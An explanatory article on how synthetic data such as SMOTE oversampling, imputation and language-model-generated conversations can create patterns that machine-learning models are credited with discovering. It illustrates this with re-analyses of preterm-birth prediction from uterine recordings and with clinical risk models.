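# How synthetic data can create the patterns that machine-learning models are credited with discovering

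## Synthetic data and how a model comes to be credited with a finding

Synthetic data are values, records, images or text produced by a procedure or a model instead of measured or written by people. They can make a model appear to have found something that is not there. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) gave random labels to random points, then added artificial points to the rarer class before setting the test cases aside. The classifier they trained scored 0.95 on its test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Without the artificial points, it scored 0.49.

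Random labels hold no pattern, so whatever the classifier learned came from the artificial points. This is a manufactured regularity, a pattern that comes from how someone filled in, balanced or generated the data rather than from the thing studied. Researchers routinely do all three, and many then treat the trained model as a source of knowledge about patients, genes or language.

### Filling in, balancing and generating

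Imputation means filling in missing values with estimates made from the values that are present. If a third of the patients in a hospital table have no blood pressure reading, an analyst might enter the average of the other readings, or predict each missing one from the patient's age and weight. Sometimes the estimates are the end product. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) gives the example of recommendation systems, which in effect estimate the ratings users never gave. More often, imputation prepares a table for later analysis, and *Predicting missing values* (2026) argues that the goal is then a valid analysis, not the closest possible guess at each missing value.

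Oversampling means adding copies or variants of the rarer class until the classes are closer in size. The usual reason is that a classifier can do well by ignoring a rare class. In a mammography data set with 10,923 ordinary samples and 260 calcifications, a program that labels everything ordinary is right 97.68% of the time and finds no calcification at all. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2011), in *SMOTE*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2002, used these data to show a weakness of plain copying: a decision tree draws a tight little box around each copied point and learns nothing about the space between. Their alternative, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique or SMOTE, makes new points in that space:

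1. Pick a point x from the rare class.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours within the rare class (Chawla and colleagues used five) and pick one of them at random, y.
3. Draw a random number t between 0 and 1.
4. Add the point x + t(y − x) to the data, with the rare class as its label.

If x = (6, 4) and y = (4, 3), then y − x = (−2, −1). If t comes out as 0.3, the new point is (6 − 0.6, 4 − 0.3) = (5.4, 3.7), three tenths of the way along the straight line from x to y. To triple the rare class, the program does this twice for every original point. The rule does not use the common-class points, so a new point may land among common cases and still be labeled rare.

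SMOTE takes a few lines of code, works with any classifier and is widely used. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted 34,416 works that cite the original paper, about half of them outside computer science. Medicine was the largest field in their random sample of applications.

Model-generated data are records, images or text that a trained model produces. A current example is training data for programs that monitor deployed language models. Real conversations with labels such as "dangerous" are scarce, so developers ask another language model to write them. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) did this with four language models. Each received a definition of the class, one hand-written example and a request for new and varied conversations, and generation continued until there were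 300 per class. Nobody had these conversations, and each one's label is the class the prompt specified.

### Scores, attributions and probes

Researchers usually credit a model with a discovery because it scores well on held-out data. They set some cases aside, train the model on the rest and test it on the cases they set aside. When they have few cases, they may use cross-validation, which means splitting the data into, for example, ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. A model that had only memorised its training cases would fail such a test, so a good score is evidence that the model has found something general, provided the held-out cases are new to it.

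The usual score for data with a rare class is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two sick patients get risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The sick patient has the higher score in three of the four sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

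Feature attribution gives a different sort of credit by dividing a model's prediction among its inputs. Researchers often take the inputs with the largest shares for the causes or markers of a disease. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the most used method, SHAP, which is based on a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates it with a model that has two inputs, fever and cough. The model gives people with both symptoms a risk of 80 and everyone else 0. The four combinations are equally common, so the average risk is 20, and SHAP divides the 60 points by which a patient with both symptoms exceeds that average. If the fever is revealed first, it gets 20 points, because the average risk among people with a fever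 is 40, and the cough gets the remaining 40. If the cough is revealed first, the shares are reversed. SHAP averages over all orders, so each symptom gets 30.

These numbers describe the model and the data that went into it, and neither has to match the disease. The averages include every row the analyst supplies, synthetic or not. If oversampling raised the share of people with both symptoms from a quarter to a half, the average risk would be 40 and the average among people with a fever would be 60. Each symptom would then get 20 points instead of 30, although the patient's predicted risk would still be 80.

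The last kind of credit is based on a network's internal workings. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on those activations to test whether they encode some property, such as whether a sentence is true or a situation is dangerous. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, because they take readings without changing it. A linear probe, the common form, multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, adds a constant b and converts the result into class probabilities. It learns only W and b.

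*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for reading networks, explains that a probe's high accuracy shows only that a property can be decoded from a network's activations. It is easy to conclude from such a score that the network "knows" the property. But the network may never use it, and the probe may be detecting something correlated with it, as word frequency is with part of speech. A probe can even do well on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits let a probe reduce its error from 8% to 2%.

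The survey describes a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference, which they named selectivity, shows how much of the score comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise, but not whether the real labels coincide with an accidental pattern in how the examples were produced. When a language model wrote the examples, the second problem is the more likely one.

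### Four routes from the procedure to the finding

Synthetic data can create the finding by putting copies or near-copies of test cases into the training data. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data, or about the answer, reaches the model during training. With SMOTE, it happens when the researcher oversamples the whole data set before splitting it. If x then falls in the training part and y in the test part, a new point that SMOTE made between them may also fall in the training part. A point nine-tenths of the way from x to y is nearly a copy of y and carries the same label, so the classifier gets y right because it has in effect already seen it. A language model can cause similar leakage by reproducing questions from a public benchmark in text it writes to train another model.

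Resampling before splitting is a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues obtained the full text of 110 applications of SMOTE and found it in 46. Adjusting for the growth of the literature, they estimate the share at 37%, with an interval from about 26% to 48%. The harm comes from the new rows as well as the order of the steps. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a much-used data set on customers who leave a telephone company, compares SMOTE with class weighting, which makes errors on the rare class count for more and adds no rows. With the same faulty order of steps, only SMOTE inflated the score. Leakage is also a much older and broader problem than oversampling. The audit cites a catalogue by Kapoor and Narayanan of 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and several of the failure modes it lists can occur without synthetic data.

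Imputation can also create a pattern that an analyst later finds, because the pattern is built into the filled-in values. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) demonstrates this with 5,000 pairs of numbers, X₁ and X₂, in which about half of the X₁ values are missing at random. The obvious way to fill them in is to predict each missing X₁ from its X₂ by regression, which places every filled-in point exactly on the regression line. An analyst who then estimates how X₂ depends on X₁ gets a slope of about 1.5, when the true value is 1.

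The slope is the covariance of X₁ and X₂ divided by the variance of X₁. Filling in predictions leaves the covariance unchanged but removes the scatter of X₁ around the line, so the variance shrinks and the slope grows. With half the values missing and a correlation of ρ between the two variables, the slope grows by a factor of 2/(1 + ρ²). Filling in random draws from around the predictions restores the scatter, and the estimate returns to about 1.01.

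Random draws correct the slope, but they do not make a test score valid. If X₂ is the outcome that a model should predict, such as whether a patient died, a test patient's filled-in X₁ still derives from that patient's own outcome, which no doctor would know in advance. Cruder methods leak more of the outcome. Suppose a blood test has no bearing on a disease, but its measured values happen to average 5.2 among the sick and 5.0 among the healthy. If an analyst fills each gap with the average of the patient's own group, every sick patient with a gap gets a value of exactly 5.2. A decision tree can isolate that value with two cuts, so the score on held-out patients rises, and SHAP may well rank the useless blood test near the top.

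The generator's assumptions can also become structure in the data. SMOTE assumes that whatever lies between two rare cases is also a rare case. For example, a "thyroid disease" class might contain a handful of patients, some with far too much hormone and some with far too little. Halfway between them is a normal hormone level, which SMOTE would label diseased. Elreedy and Atiya, whose work Intharah and colleagues review, derived the distribution of SMOTE's points and showed that it does not in general match that of the rare class. Blagus and Lusa found that in data with very many variables, SMOTE reduces the variability of the rare class and introduces correlations between its members. Imputation by smoothing has a similar effect, because it fills gaps using similar cases and so makes those cases more alike.

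SMOTE also leaves a geometric pattern in the data. It places each new point on a straight line between two real ones, whereas three measured records with several continuous variables hardly ever lie on one line. Ganev and colleagues used this in a privacy attack that finds three records on one line and labels the middle one artificial. If no three real records lie on one line, the attack separates real from artificial records without error. Any sufficiently flexible model could find the same pattern, which comes from SMOTE.

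Whether an assumption is harmful depends on whether it is true. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, therefore classify synthetic data by the assumptions built into them. Data simulated from the rules of a game or the law of gravity can be reliable with almost no observations. Even data derived directly from observations can mislead if they are extended using poor assumptions.

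A trained generator can replace the variety of its source with its own habits. SMOTE's assumption is visible in its formula, but nobody wrote down the habits of a language model. It may favour certain phrases, lengths and plots, and if it makes its dangerous conversations wordier than its harmless ones, a probe can separate the two by length. Checkervarty's measurements hint at how uniform generated text can be. A probe for high-stakes situations that was trained on only one kind of generated conversation scored an AUC of 0.98 on the other generated kinds, while the same test with real conversations gave 0.87. For a probe that judges whether a reply followed the user's instruction, the figures were 0.80 and 0.59. One possible explanation is that the generated kinds resemble one another more than the real kinds do. This evidence is only suggestive, because the real conversations may also have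 noisier labels, and Checkervarty uses the figures for another purpose, to show that the concepts keep the same order in both sources.

### When the added structure is wanted

Much synthetic data is meant to add a pattern. Chawla and colleagues took the idea for SMOTE from handwriting research by Ha and Bunke, who rotated and skewed real characters to make more training examples. Making variants of existing examples like this is called data augmentation. A network that sees the same 6 at many small angles, always labeled 6, learns to ignore small rotations. Whoever made the variants deliberately built in the assumption that rotating a character doesn't change what it is. That assumption is sound within limits, but a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

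Synthetic data can teach a model unwanted patterns along with the intended one. In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) work with images made by pasting a patch of one photograph into another. Training on these images makes classifiers more robust but can also teach them artefacts of the mixing. Because the mixing program records which photograph each pixel came from, they can penalise the classifier during training whenever its answer for one object depends on pixels from the other photograph.

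A programmer who rotates the digits and ends up with a network that ignores rotation has succeeded. But a researcher who then studies that network would be wrong to report that it discovered, from handwriting, that a digit's angle carries no information, because the programmer assumed this when rotating the digits.

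## Predicting preterm birth from recordings of the uterus

Vandewiele and colleagues designed their random-label experiment to explain a series of near-perfect results in predicting preterm birth, which is birth before 37 completed weeks of pregnancy. About one baby in ten is preterm, and complications of preterm birth are the leading cause of death among children under five, as Tilakarathna, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) note in *Empirical mode decomposition and interpretable machine learning for preterm birth classification*. A doctor who knows that a woman is at risk can monitor her more closely and, if she seems likely to go into labour early, give steroids that help the baby's lungs mature.

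The electrohysterogram, which records the uterus's electrical activity through electrodes on the abdomen, might give early warning of preterm birth. As labour approaches, the muscle cells of the uterus become more excitable and their activity better coordinated. If this change happens earlier than usual in pregnancies that end early, a recording made weeks before the birth might show it.

### The database and the first results

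PhysioNet's *Term-Preterm EHG Database* (2012) contains one recording from each of 300 pregnancies, of which 262 ended at term and 38 preterm. A hospital in Ljubljana made the recordings between 1997 and 2005 at routine check-ups, around the 22nd or 32nd week. The compilers chose them from almost 1,300, leaving out recordings with obvious faults and pregnancies that ended in induced labour or a Caesarean. Each recording lasts 30 minutes and has three channels, which measure voltage differences between pairs of electrodes around the navel.

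The database also includes four precomputed features for each filtered signal: strength (root mean square), median frequency, peak frequency and sample entropy. Sample entropy measures how irregular a signal is. A program counts the pairs of short stretches, three readings long in this database, that match within a tolerance, then counts how many still match when each stretch is extended by one reading. If 200 pairs match at first and 50 still match after the extension, the sample entropy is −ln(50/200), or about 1.39. If all 200 still matched, it would be 0.

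A classifier that predicts "term" for every woman in the database is right 87% of the time, which is why many researchers turned to oversampling. Fergus, Cheung and colleagues (2013) were among the first, in *Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning*. They trained nine classifiers on the four features, taken from one channel. The best AUC was 0.61, and eight of the nine classifiers found none of the preterm cases in the test. Fergus and colleagues attributed this to the shortage of preterm examples and used SMOTE to increase their number from 38 to 262, after which the best AUC was 0.89. They then added clinical data such as age, weight and smoking. Only 19 preterm and 150 term records were complete enough to use, so they balanced the classes with SMOTE again, and the best AUC reached 0.95. They suggested that the approach might predict preterm birth "with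 high confidence" in real pregnancies.

The classifiers' sensitivities, the shares of preterm cases that each one found, show how many such cases were in the test set. After the first round of SMOTE, one classifier had a sensitivity of 0.8653, which is 45/52, and the other eight sensitivities are also multiples of 1/52. The test set therefore had 52 "preterm" cases, about a fifth of 262, although only 38 women in the whole database delivered early. Fergus and colleagues had oversampled the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

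### How the wrong order produces a high score

The random-label experiment isolates the effect of oversampling before splitting the data. Vandewiele and colleagues generated 10,000 points, each with five variables drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and labelled a random tenth of them positive. To balance the classes, SMOTE has to add about 8,000 artificial positives to the 1,000 real ones. If the data are split into training and test sets after that, about eight in nine positives in the test set are artificial.

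These test points are easy to recognise. SMOTE uses each real positive as a starting point eight times on average, but joins it only to its five nearest positive neighbours, so many artificial points share a line. When one of them falls in the test part, the training part usually contains others from the same line, along with the real points at its ends. A real positive in the test part is also easy to recognise, because about 16 artificial points lie on lines that end at it: eight that started from it and, on average, eight that started from a neighbour. The 9,000 negatives are scattered evenly through the space, and only a few are very close to any one line. A flexible classifier can therefore label points near the lines positive and the rest negative. It scores 0.95 because it has learned where SMOTE places points, and SMOTE placed most of the positives in the test part.

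When the data are split before oversampling, SMOTE creates synthetic points only between training points. The test positives are randomly placed, and the AUC is 0.48, about the same as without oversampling.

Santos, Soares and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Validation for Imbalanced Datasets*, compared oversampling before and after splitting the data, using 86 real data sets and 15 oversampling methods. They measured the gap between the AUC on the training data and the AUC on the test data. A wide gap usually indicates overfitting, meaning that a classifier has fitted details of its training cases that do not recur in new ones. The average gap was 0.069 without oversampling, 0.087 when they applied SMOTE to the training folds only, and 0.023 when they applied it to all the data before splitting. Oversampling before splitting therefore also hides the wide gap that might have alerted a careful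 researcher to the mistake.

Santos and colleagues also found that almost all the papers that studied imbalanced data as a subject in itself split the data before oversampling. Oversampling first was most common where researchers only wanted to solve a particular classification problem, perhaps because they thought of SMOTE as a routine step in preparing the data. The preterm-birth studies belong to this second group.

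### Eleven studies run again

In January 2020, Vandewiele and colleagues went through the 160 works that cited the original paper on the database and found 24 machine-learning studies with clear prediction results. Eleven appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data. Eight had tested on a subset of the recordings, usually without giving a reason. Using a subset avoids the imbalance but makes the scores less certain. Two had cut the recordings into segments, so pieces of one woman's recording could be in both the training and test sets.

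Only three studies seemed sound, and their results were modest. One, by Ryu and Park, raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.60 by adding a new feature. Another reported an accuracy of 0.89 on the later recordings, where predicting a term birth every time gives 0.86.

Vandewiele and colleagues then rebuilt the eleven suspect studies. They programmed more than fifty features from the published descriptions, used the same type of classifier and oversampler as each study, and ran every pipeline twice, once oversampling before the split and once after. Where a paper left out a detail, they filled it in as optimistically as they could, for example by choosing the settings that gave the best performance. This favours the original studies, so missing details are unlikely to explain a rebuilt pipeline's poor score.

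The table shows five of the seven studies that reported an AUC, those by Fergus, Ren, Idowu, Ahmed and Jager, each with colleagues. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that adds more points around rare cases with many common-class neighbours.

| Study | Classifier and oversampler | Reported AUC | Rebuilt, oversampled before splitting | Rebuilt, oversampled after splitting | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
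| Fergus and colleagues | Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Ren and colleagues | AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Idowu and colleagues | Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Jager and colleagues | Quadratic discriminant, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

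Across all eleven studies, the AUC with correct oversampling and default settings was between 0.47 and 0.62. Vandewiele and colleagues could come close to the published scores only by oversampling before splitting the data. A close match does not prove that the original researchers did the same, but eleven close matches, with different features and classifiers, are strong evidence that they did. For Fergus and colleagues, the fractions with a denominator of 52 also point to this error.

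Correct oversampling helped a little, raising the AUC by 0.016 to 0.112 compared with no oversampling. When Vandewiele and colleagues also tuned the settings and picked the best of 19 oversampling methods for each study, the AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.65. They note that these gains agree with an earlier comparison by Kovács on 104 data sets, which found an average gain of 4 to 10%, and that the 40 to 50% gains implied by some of the published work are highly unlikely.

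Even the small gains are uncertain. With 38 preterm and 262 term cases, the AUC of a classifier that guesses has a standard error of about 0.05, so scores from 0.40 to 0.60 are compatible with guessing. Only two of the eleven pipelines beat 0.60 with default settings. Some of the improvements, such as the one from 0.44 to 0.47 in the table, stay below 0.5. The best of 19 methods on so few cases will also tend to look better than it is, unless the method is chosen using only training data.

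### What the recordings got the credit for

The high scores made some properties of the signal look like signs of an early birth. For example, Ren and colleagues used a technique called empirical mode decomposition to split each recording into components from fast to slow, then computed the entropy, a measure of irregularity, of the first ten. The AUC was 0.99, so the irregularity of these components seemed to distinguish preterm from term pregnancies.

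Fergus and colleagues also ranked their four features by "discriminant capabilities" using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. This method doesn't use the labels (term or preterm), so the ranking doesn't show how well each feature separates the two groups. Peak frequency could have come first simply because it varies a lot from woman to woman.

They also ran the classifiers on the clinical facts alone, got an AUC of at most 0.55, and took the drop from 0.95 as a sign that the uterine signals play a significant role. They describe this run as balanced with SMOTE, but list its sample sizes as 38 preterm and 262 term cases. Two of the classifiers had an error of 12.67%, or 38 in 300, which is the error rate of always answering "term". The higher AUC therefore almost certainly came from data with artificial cases and the lower one from data without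 them, and the artificial cases alone could explain the difference.

Vandewiele and colleagues also measured how well each feature separates the two groups by itself, with no classifier and no artificial data. The best was a sample entropy, computed after two rounds of empirical mode decomposition and a further filtering step, with an AUC of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Most of the other leading features had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.68, after reversing the direction of those that are lower in preterm cases.

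Even 0.69 probably overstates how well the best feature predicts preterm birth, because Vandewiele and colleagues picked it from a few thousand candidates per signal. The best of 3,000 independent noise features would be expected to reach about 0.68 on a database of this size. Many of the real features are closely related, which lowers that figure, so sample entropy may carry some information. But an AUC of 0.69, which is far below 0.99, is weak evidence that a feature chosen this way predicts early birth.

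A feature that is useless by itself can still be useful in combination. For example, if births are early when exactly one of two features is high, neither feature separates the groups alone, but together they do so perfectly. Nieto-del-Amor, Beskhani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Assessment of Dispersion and Bubble Entropy Measures for Enhancing Preterm Birth Prediction* that non-linear classifiers could predict well from features that seem uninformative one by one. However, the rebuilt pipelines did combine the features, several of them with non-linear classifiers, and the best default score was 0.62.

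### Later studies of the same signals

Adetunji and Oyewusi (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, used all 300 recordings and derived 92 features from the ready-made ones. They estimated every step, including how to fill in missing values, from the training recordings alone, and gave preterm cases more weight instead of adding artificial ones. The AUC was 0.493, with a reported interval from 0.467 to 0.520. The interval is probably too narrow, because it comes from 3,000 predictions, ten for each woman, but is about as wide as 3,000 different women would give. An uncertainty of 0.10 in either direction is more realistic. The model was also a logistic regression, which would miss the kind of combination described above.

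Adetunji and Oyewusi also ranked the features. The lowest peak frequency among the three channels received a weight in 98% of the training runs, and the weight was clearly negative on average, but the model predicted no better than chance. The training sets of different runs share most of their recordings, so a coincidence among the 38 preterm cases will appear in nearly all of them. A stable ranking is therefore no evidence that the top feature matters. A review, *Electrohysterography for Uterine Contractility Monitoring* (2026), still lists peak frequency and the speed at which the signal travels as informative about preterm birth, though it notes that the evidence is largely retrospective. The 92 features did not include travel speed, so the result does not test that part of the claim.

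Some researchers who kept each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set have done better. Adetunji and Oyewusi cite AUCs of about 0.74 to 0.78 for a deep-learning model that learns from sequences. According to Healthcare in Europe, a deep-learning model by Goldsztejn and Nehorai predicts preterm birth from recordings made around the 31st week, with performance comparable to the clinical standards for detecting imminent labour. The model also uses clinical information, so its score does not show how much the recordings contribute.

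Tilakarathna and colleagues reached 0.82 without oversampling on a smaller sister data set of 26 recordings. This was the best result among combinations of nine classifiers, four signal components and two ways of cutting up the recordings. The recordings also come from only 18 pregnancies, and the public files do not link recordings to pregnancies well enough to keep all of a woman's recordings in either the training data or the test data. Tilakarathna and colleagues acknowledge this and call for larger groups of women before anyone draws clinical conclusions.

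Two studies from 2022 reported near-perfect scores while warning against oversampling before the split or avoiding artificial data. In *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth*, Nieto Del-Amor, Prats-Boluda and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier work for oversampling before the split. Their best strategy added no artificial cases and gave an AUC of 0.945. They chose their features with a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations and keeps improving the best. With so few preterm cases, such a search can fit the features to the women in the test set if it uses data from any of them.

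*Prediction of Preterm Delivery from Unbalanced EHG Database* (Mohammadi Far, Beiramvand and colleagues, 2022) reported an accuracy of 99.7% using three types of feature, including sample entropy, and no synthetic data, so oversampling cannot explain the figure. The result is hard to reconcile with the rebuilt pipelines and with Adetunji and Oyewusi's result on the same recordings, and it needs an independent rerun before anyone relies on it.

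The same paper raises a further problem with testing on artificial cases. A sensitivity of 90% on a balanced set does not show whether the missed cases were real or artificial. The classifier would miss 26 of the 262 preterm cases, and all 26 could be among the 38 real ones. Its sensitivity for real women would then be 32%.

A year later, the group nevertheless returned to balancing. In *Prediction of Preterm Labor from the Electrohysterogram Signals* (2023), Mohammadi Far and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.99 for early recordings and 0.98 for later ones. The early score is for 143 preterm and 143 term cases, although the database has only 19 early preterm recordings. The group lists balancing before feature selection and data splitting. They also measured sensitivity on the real recordings alone, which addresses their earlier worry but does not remove the leak if the classifier was trained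 on artificial neighbours of those recordings.

Studies have continued to report high scores. In *LaborEase*, Cheema, Mohy-Ud-Din and colleagues (2025) combined new recordings with the Ljubljana ones for a portable recording device, applied a version of SMOTE that also deletes doubtful points, and reported a cross-validated accuracy of 0.90. In May 2026, *Improved classification of term and preterm births from electrohysterogram signals* (2026) reported AUCs of 0.947 and 0.959 for 300 pregnancies. It reported that the strongest predictor was a new feature, "model error", which measures how far the signal departs from the predictions of a simple forecasting formula.

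Neither result proves that the error was repeated, since a high score can have other causes, including a good new feature. But an AUC of 0.95 from recordings like these is reason to ask when the data were balanced and how many real women with preterm births were in the test set.

Cheema and colleagues used a newer method, a generative adversarial network, to produce additional uterine recordings for this task in *Electrohysterogram Data Augmentation Using Generative Adversarial Network for Pregnancy Outcome Prediction* (2025). One part of the network, the generator, makes artificial examples while another part tries to tell them from real ones. If the generator learns from all 300 women before the data are split, its output can carry information about the test women into the training data, as SMOTE's interpolation does.

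## Invented patients in clinical risk models

Researchers can avoid the leak that inflated the preterm-birth scores if they split their data first and add synthetic patients only to the training part. Every test patient is then real, and the AUC is a fair estimate of how well the model ranks new patients. But the synthetic patients can still change the weight the model gives each feature and the risks it predicts, and they can make a chance difference between groups look statistically significant.

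### How interpolation narrows a class

Suppose a measurement such as blood pressure has mean μ and variance σ² in the rare class. SMOTE combines a patient's value X with the chosen neighbour's value Y to create a new value Z = (1 − t)X + tY, where t is the random number between 0 and 1.

If X and Y are independent, then for any given t, Z has mean μ and variance [(1 − t)² + t²]σ². Over all values of t, (1 − t)² and t² each average 1/3, so the variance of Z is two thirds of σ². The spread shrinks because a synthetic value is usually very extreme only when both X and Y are extreme.

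A true nearest neighbour Y is not independent of X, because SMOTE selects it for its similarity to X. If the correlation between X and Y is ρ, the variance of the synthetic value Z is (2 + ρ)/3 times σ². With ρ = 0.9, the variance falls by only about 3%.

How similar the neighbours are depends largely on the number of variables. With three variables and a thousand rare patients, most patients have a neighbour who is similar in all three. With 10,000 gene measurements and 40 patients, all patients are about equally far apart, and even the nearest neighbour has similar values for hardly any genes. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, confirmed in simulations that neighbours are nearly independent when there are very many variables, but not when there are few.

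*Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) proves that SMOTE reproduces the distribution of the rare class as the number of neighbours becomes small relative to the number of rare cases. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) finds that this happens faster with fewer neighbours and recommends using only one. However, SMOTE with very near neighbours preserves the spread of the rare class because it almost copies the patients, and the 2024 paper notes that the new points may then lie too close to the old ones.

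*Supervised Machine Learning Based Noninvasive Prediction of Atrial Flutter Mechanism*, a study of a heart-rhythm disorder, multiplies the step towards the neighbour by 3/2 instead. This restores the variance exactly, but it puts a third of the synthetic patients beyond the neighbour, where there may be no real patients.

A narrower class makes a feature look more decisive. Suppose 20 patients have a complication and 180 do not, and a laboratory value is on average 0.3 standard deviations higher in the 20. A t-test gives t = 1.27 and a p-value of about 0.20, which is weak evidence of a difference. SMOTE then adds 160 synthetic patients to the smaller group. Its average stays about the same, but if the neighbours are independent, its variance falls by about 30%. The test then gives t = 3.08 and a p-value of about 0.002. Most of the increase in t comes from the larger sample, since counting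 each real patient nine times would give t = 2.85, and the rest comes from the lower variance.

Blagus and Lusa therefore advise using such p-values only to rank variables. The ranking stays largely the same because SMOTE reduces the spread of every variable by about the same factor, but many more variables pass any fixed significance threshold.

The effect depends on the classifier. Linear discriminant analysis weights a feature by the gap between the class averages divided by the average variance within the classes, so in the example it would give the laboratory value about 17% more weight. If every feature's weight rises by 17%, the predicted classes hardly change, and Blagus and Lusa found little effect on a classifier of this type. But the predicted probabilities become too extreme, because future patients will have the original spread.

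Synthetic patients can strongly distort nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new patient the label of the most similar training patients. If the two classes do not differ in a variable with variance σ², the average squared difference between a new patient and a real training patient is 2σ². For a synthetic patient it is σ² + ⅔σ², or about 1.67σ². Over thousands of variables, this small difference adds up and makes a synthetic patient the nearest neighbour of almost everyone.

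Blagus and Lusa tested SMOTE on 247 breast cancer patients with 22,283 gene measurements each, where the rare class was the 34 tumours without estrogen receptors. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classified 92.5% of the common class and 29.4% of the rare class before SMOTE, and 15.6% and 99.6% after it. The improvement on the rare class is misleading on its own, because the AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.58.

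### Feature rankings before and after balancing

Stańdo, Cavus and Biecek (2023) made the broadest comparison of explanations in *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems*. They used 21 data sets with only continuous variables, in which the common class was between 1.5 and 130 times as large as the rare one. They set the test data aside first, then trained logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost models (which add up many small decision trees) on the original training data and on versions balanced by six methods, including SMOTE. They computed all explanations on the same test data, so any difference between them came from the models.

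Stańdo and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation:

- A partial dependence profile sets one feature to a given value for every patient, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve.
- An accumulated local effects profile draws a similar curve from small local changes, which is more reliable when features are correlated.
- Permutation importance shuffles one column and measures how much the model's performance drops.

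The researchers compared two curves by taking the standard deviation of the difference between them. The result is 0 for parallel curves and 0.58 for two straight lines that cross, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other falling from 1 to 0. On the real data, most values were below 0.07, so balancing usually bent the curves without reversing them. One exception was a data set on diseased trees, where random forests trained on data balanced by two methods that discard common cases gave curves of a completely different shape.

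The importance scores changed more often. After SMOTE, they differed significantly from the original model's in 50% of tests for random forests, 46% for XGBoost and 40% for logistic regression. Methods that create no synthetic data had similar effects. Random copying gave 43%, 47% and 44%, so much of the change comes from altering the class sizes rather than from interpolation.

Balancing the classes changes the curves partly by changing their scale. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and some factor raises a patient's risk from 1% to 2%. Balancing multiplies every patient's odds by 99, so the two predictions become 50% and 67%. The factor still doubles the odds, but the curve now climbs 17 points instead of one. Balancing also stretches SHAP values computed on probabilities, but not those computed on the logarithm of the odds, because there it adds the same constant to every prediction.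 For a logistic regression that fits the data well, balancing changes only this constant on average, which may be why Stańdo and colleagues found that every balancing method altered the curves of their logistic regressions.

Other work points to larger changes. *Towards Understanding How Data Augmentation Works with Imbalanced Data* (Dablain and Chawla, 2023) reports tests on three image and five tabular data sets. Oversampling changed some models' weights by more than 100% and changed which features mattered most, although overall accuracy measures moved only modestly. For a master's thesis, *Hyperparameter Sensitivity of SMOTE and its Effects on Model Explainability*, Holmin (2026) trained XGBoost models on 11 medical data sets. The more synthetic patients SMOTE added, the further the SHAP values moved from those of a model trained without them. The number of neighbours SMOTE used made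 no systematic difference.

*Synthesizing Electronic Health Records for Predictive Models in Low-Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* compares random forests trained on different versions of the same hospital records. In the model trained on the original data, being over 60 was the most important feature by SHAP, followed by female sex. After SMOTE, being over 60 fell to fifth, behind four admission diagnoses led by sepsis and local infections. Age stayed first in models trained on records from a generator. A doctor who saw only the SMOTE model would get a different idea of who is at risk.

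In the other study, *Impact of Nature of Medical Data on Machine and Deep Learning* (2024), Gholampour tried to identify stroke cases among 1,102 people over 78. Ten classifiers trained without synthetic patients found fewer than 5% of the strokes, with AUCs below 0.57. After SMOTE made 62 synthetic stroke patients from 20 real ones, the best classifiers found 88% and the AUC was 0.93. But SHAP ranked place of residence and type of work as the most important features. Hypertension and heart disease, two of the best-established causes of stroke, ranked lower, and blood glucose did not stand out. Gholampour concluded that the clinical validity of SMOTE is questionable.

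The ranking is a good reason to distrust this model, but it does not prove that SMOTE changed the order. Gholampour gives no SHAP ranking for a model trained without SMOTE, and hypertension may separate patients less well in a group where nearly everyone is around 80. Gholampour also describes the test group as including the 20 real patients and the 62 synthetic ones, so the 0.93 score has the same flaw as the preterm-birth results.

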